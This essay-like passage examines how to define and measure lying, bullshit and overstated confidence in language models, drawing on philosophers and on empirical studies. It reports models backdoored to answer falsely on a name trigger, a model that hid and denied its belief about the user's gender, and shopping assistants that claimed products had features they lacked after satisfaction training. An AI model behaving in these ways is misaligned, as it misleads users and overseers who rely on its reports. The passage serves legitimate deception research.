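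Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, thinks all these conditions draw the line in an arbitrary place. He compares them to a law that defines theft as taking at least $100 worth of property, when taking $40 is plainly the same kind of wrong. He thinks liars are to blame because they expect anyone who trusts them to end up with a less accurate view of *p*. He makes this expectation a requirement for lying, and it depends on what both the listener and the speaker think.

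Krauss leaves open how to measure accuracy, but squared error is a common choice. If the speaker's confidence is *c*, and the statement moves the listener's confidence from *y*₀ to *y*₁, the damage that the speaker expects is

(*y*₁ − *c*)² − (*y*₀ − *c*)².

In Krauss's main example, a speaker who is 51% sure of *p* asserts it, and the listener's confidence in *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. If the speaker had been only 5% sure, the expected damage would have been 0.36. Krauss concludes that the two speakers are to blame for the same reason and differ only in degree, even though the first thought *p* was slightly more likely true than false.

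In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) replies that this requirement excludes some obvious lies. If the listener is already certain of a falsehood, a liar who repeats it can't make the listener's view any less accurate. The requirement also makes some honest people blameworthy. Suppose a speaker and a listener are both 80% sure of *p*, and the speaker says so plainly enough to raise the listener's confidence to about 93%. On the formula above, this does the same expected damage as a speaker who is certain of *p* denying it and lowering the listener's confidence from 10% to 9%.

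In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili answers Krauss by separating two wrongs. A lie is insincere, and more so the surer the speaker is that it is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and Krauss's expected damage may be a good measure of how bad those attempts are. Marsili regards the speaker with a confidence of 0.51 as a borderline case, but leans towards saying the speaker hasn't lied.

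On the most demanding view of honesty, speakers lie to some degree whenever they are less sure than they sound. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. Speakers can weaken an assertion with "I think" or strengthen it with "I swear". Jung objects that Krauss's requirement excludes bald-faced lies, which fool nobody. But Krauss asks only what would happen if the listener trusted the speaker, so many bald-faced lies meet his requirement.

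The table applies these conditions to four speakers who each assert *p* without hedging. Its assumptions are that outright disbelief means a confidence in *p* of 0.1 or less, "probably false" means 0.25 or less, a plain assertion conveys a confidence of 0.9, and the listener starts at 0.5.

| Condition for lying | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes outright that *p* is false | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
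| Believes that *p* is false or probably false | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Thinks *p* more likely false than true | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Does not believe that *p* is true | Met | Met | Met | Unclear |
| Expects to leave the listener less accurate (listener moves to 0.8) | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Expects to leave the listener less accurate (listener moves to 0.95) | Met | Met | Met | Met |
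| Is less confident than the assertion conveys | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Everyone agrees about the speaker at 0.05, so researchers can ignore the dispute if they test a model only on facts to which it assigns a very high probability. The dispute matters when the speaker is only moderately confident, as a sales assistant might be in claiming that a product will suit the customer. In such cases, Marsili's condition seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by a lie. Someone who is 70% sure that the bank is open and says "it's open" has been careless, but few people would call it lying.

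### Unsure or changeable?

All these conditions assume that the speaker has a definite degree of confidence. A model that answers "yes" on 60% of runs may not have one, because its answers could come from a view that changes between runs rather than from constant uncertainty.

Suppose Ruth is 60% sure, every day, that the local museum opens on Mondays. Tom is certain that it does on 60% of mornings and certain that it doesn't on the others. If both must answer yes or no each day, Ruth will always say yes because that is her best guess, while Tom's answers will change. Under MASK's rule, someone has a belief if three neutral answers agree. Ruth always passes, but Tom passes only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Agreement between answers therefore doesn't show how sure someone was when giving them.

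A tester can tell Ruth and Tom apart by asking each of them for a rating every day. Ruth will always say 60, while Tom will say 100 on some days and 0 on others. Their averages are the same, so the tester has to look at the separate ratings. A model's belief can change between conversations, as Tom's does from one morning to the next, so the tester should ask for the rating in the same conversation as the answer.

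Tom can lie. If he is certain this morning that the museum is closed but tells a visitor it is open so that he can sell her a ticket, he asserts what he believes to be false. This is a lie even if he would have said the same thing sincerely yesterday, because none of the conditions in the table depends on what the speaker thinks at any other time.

A certainty that vanishes overnight can still be a belief, though someone might object that it is an in-between case at best. A card player believes she holds two aces only as long as the hand lasts, and she can lie about them even if she has forgotten them by the next deal. Her belief lasts long enough to affect how she bets as well as what she says. If Tom's view changed with every sentence, it would not guide anything else he did, and he would have no belief for his statement to contradict.

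### Must the belief be present when the model speaks?

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested models that behave rather like Tom. Kretschmar and colleagues had trained them to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Without the trigger, the tested models were right at least 90% of the time. With a female name in the message, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B answered falsely and, on average, rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct.

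If a contrary belief in any context is enough for a lie, these false answers are lies, because the models give the true answer when the name is missing. If the belief must be present in the same context, the answers may be sincere mistakes. Asad and colleagues lean towards the view that the answers are sincere, and say that the models behave as though they believe them. The ratings could also be part of a trained reflex, in which case the models may believe neither answer.

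One reason to count a belief that a model holds in at least one context is that the person misled is harmed either way. A customer who buys a car with bad brakes doesn't care which of the dealer's employees knew about them. Under the stricter rule, a developer could also train a model to lose its belief in a fault whenever a customer asks about it. Its denials would then not count as lies, but customers would be no better off.

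But in that case the developer has deceived the customers, and we can say so without calling the model a liar. A salesman who sincerely repeats what a dishonest manager told him hasn't lied either. Counting beliefs from any context would also make forgetting and sensible changes of mind count as lying. If the chatbot learned from a notice that the manufacturer had fixed a gearbox, it would be lying when it said so, because in conversations without the notice it still believes the gearbox is faulty.

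Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the belief in the same context as the statement because they want detectors to respond to lying itself. A probe that reads a model's activations during a statement can't detect a belief that exists only in another conversation.

A speaker can contradict a stored belief without lying. A tired father who writes his son's birthday on his daughter's school form knows her birthday, but he has only made a slip. Marsili excludes slips by requiring speakers to be aware that they are being insincere. It is unclear whether models are aware of anything in this sense. A weaker requirement is that the contrary belief be available when the model makes the statement and affect something else the model does or would do in that conversation. A fact that is stored in the weights but unused doesn't meet this requirement.

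### Indifference to truth

Talk like Nick's is bullshit in the philosophical sense that Harry Frankfurt defined in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and what he says may happen to be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". Nick wants the journalist to think that he is describing his party's priorities, when he is only trying to look informed.

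Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that language models neither lie nor hallucinate, because both require some concern for the truth, and that models are designed only to give the impression of describing the world. They call the output bullshit, which is "hard" if the speaker tries to mislead people about what it is doing and "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth.

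This is hard to reconcile with the evidence if it is a claim about all models. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The model used that belief to choose the right grammatical endings in French and then denied having it, and its denial depended on keeping track of what it believed.

The claim that models are bullshitting is more plausible for subjects on which they have no settled belief, but a speaker can lack a belief without being indifferent to the truth. A doctor who can't decide between two diagnoses may still care which is right. And an advertiser may have a firm opinion of a shampoo and ignore it when he writes the ad. To show that a model is bullshitting, researchers would have to show that its statements stay the same whatever it believes.

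It is also odd to call something indifferent if it has no concerns at all. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by applying the term "bullshit" to the process that produces the statements. Any process that rewards convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy produces bullshit, even without a bullshitter. This fits training on ratings from people who can't check the answers, but it fits less well where developers reward correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

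### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, they estimated the model's belief as a probability between 0 and 1 and recorded whether it claimed that the statement was true or false. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim:

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) ÷ *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

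Here *μ*₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements claimed to be true. A correlation near 1 means the model's claims match its beliefs, and one near −1 means they are systematically the opposite. The index is close to 0 in both cases and close to 1 if beliefs and claims are unrelated.

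They applied the index to shopping assistants built on small Llama models, before and after further training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The prompt included information that the cheapest of three products had the feature the user wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about the feature. The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B assistant claimed the product had the feature.

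| What the prompt told the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mainly become indifferent to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what was true.

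The index can't settle whether a model has beliefs, because computing it requires a measure of belief. Liang and colleagues used the probability of the model's first token in reply to a multiple-choice question as that measure. Kang's experiments with swapped answer letters show that such a probability can reflect the answer's letter more than its content.

A high index also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to the truth. Suppose that a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that it claims a statement is true whenever its belief is above 0.5. The model is completely sincere, but its index is 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to 0.1, its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs, yet the index rises to 0.48. On this measure, a speaker who needs only a slight reason to say yes would look much like one who never considers the facts.

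The results for products that lack the feature look more like lying than bullshit, because the assistant had been told the feature was missing and said it was there. If the assistant believed its prompt, it contradicted a belief.

### Claiming too much certainty

The assistant that knew nothing about the feature had no such belief to contradict. It admitted not knowing in 62.3% of these cases before the training, and in only 9.7% afterwards. It presented a guess as if it had grounds for it, like a survey respondent who takes a firm position on an invented law.

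In a similar case from Marsili, Pablo has no idea whether it is raining in Madrid but says, "It is definitely raining in Madrid." Marsili thinks that Pablo is guessing or bullshitting, and may mislead people, but isn't lying. He would be lying if "definitely" meant that there is conclusive evidence of rain, because he doesn't believe there is. If Pablo is certain that Madrid is dry and says that *maybe* it is raining there, he isn't lying either, because he has only raised a possibility.

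If a model outputs "I am 95% sure" while believing that it is less sure, it is telling an ordinary lie about itself. But it may have no belief about how sure it is. "Misreported certainty" is a better name for the fault, because the term requires only that the model's stated confidence be higher than the rest of its behaviour supports.

Testers can check whether a model overstates its reliability without first settling what it believes. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts. Suppose it had said each time that it was 90% sure. At most one date can be right, so at most a third of its attempts could be right. In general, if a question has only one right answer, a model's accuracy over many runs can't exceed the share of runs that give its most common answer. If that share is 40% and the model's average stated confidence is 90%, it overstates its reliability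 by at least 50 percentage points. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but this method won't catch a model that confidently repeats the same mistake.

This shows that the confidence is unjustified, but not that it is insincere, since Tom really is certain every morning. To find out whether a model states more confidence than it acts on, a tester could offer it one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and nothing for declining. If the model's confidence is *c*, answering earns *c* − 9(1 − *c*) points on average, which is positive only if *c* is above 0.9. If a model tells a customer it is 95% sure but then declines to answer under these rules, it has probably overstated its confidence to the customer, provided it was trying to score points.

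A tester could also change only the model's reason to sound sure. Asad and colleagues did something close to this. They had models answer questions, then rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers to questions about ethical dilemmas while appearing honest, it rated those answers 0.07 for correctness and 0.44 for defensibility. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, its defensibility rating rose to 0.85, while its correctness rating fell slightly, to 0.05.

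A similar effect appeared even without a request for a falsehood. On DeceptionBench, which puts models in scenarios that pressure them, an instruction to answer correctly but as persuasively as possible raised Qwen's defensibility rating for its deceptive answers by 0.17 and its correctness rating by only 0.07. On MASK, though, the two ratings rose by about the same amount.

A barrister can argue a case well while privately doubting it, so a high rating for defensibility isn't in itself a false claim to certainty. But Asad and colleagues found that these ratings matched how confident the answers sounded to readers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same question, readers said they would be more likely to follow the one rated more defensible.

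The models trained to respond to a female name show why testers need more than one method. These models gave their false answers high ratings for both correctness and defensibility, so testers learn nothing by comparing the two ratings. They can learn more by comparing conversations with and without the name. The Qwen model rated its false answers as 87% likely to be correct when the name was present, and it was about as confident in its true answers when the name was absent. The name is irrelevant to the question, and "yes" and "no" can't both be 87% likely on the same evidence, so the model overstates its certainty in at least one conversation, whichever answer it believes.
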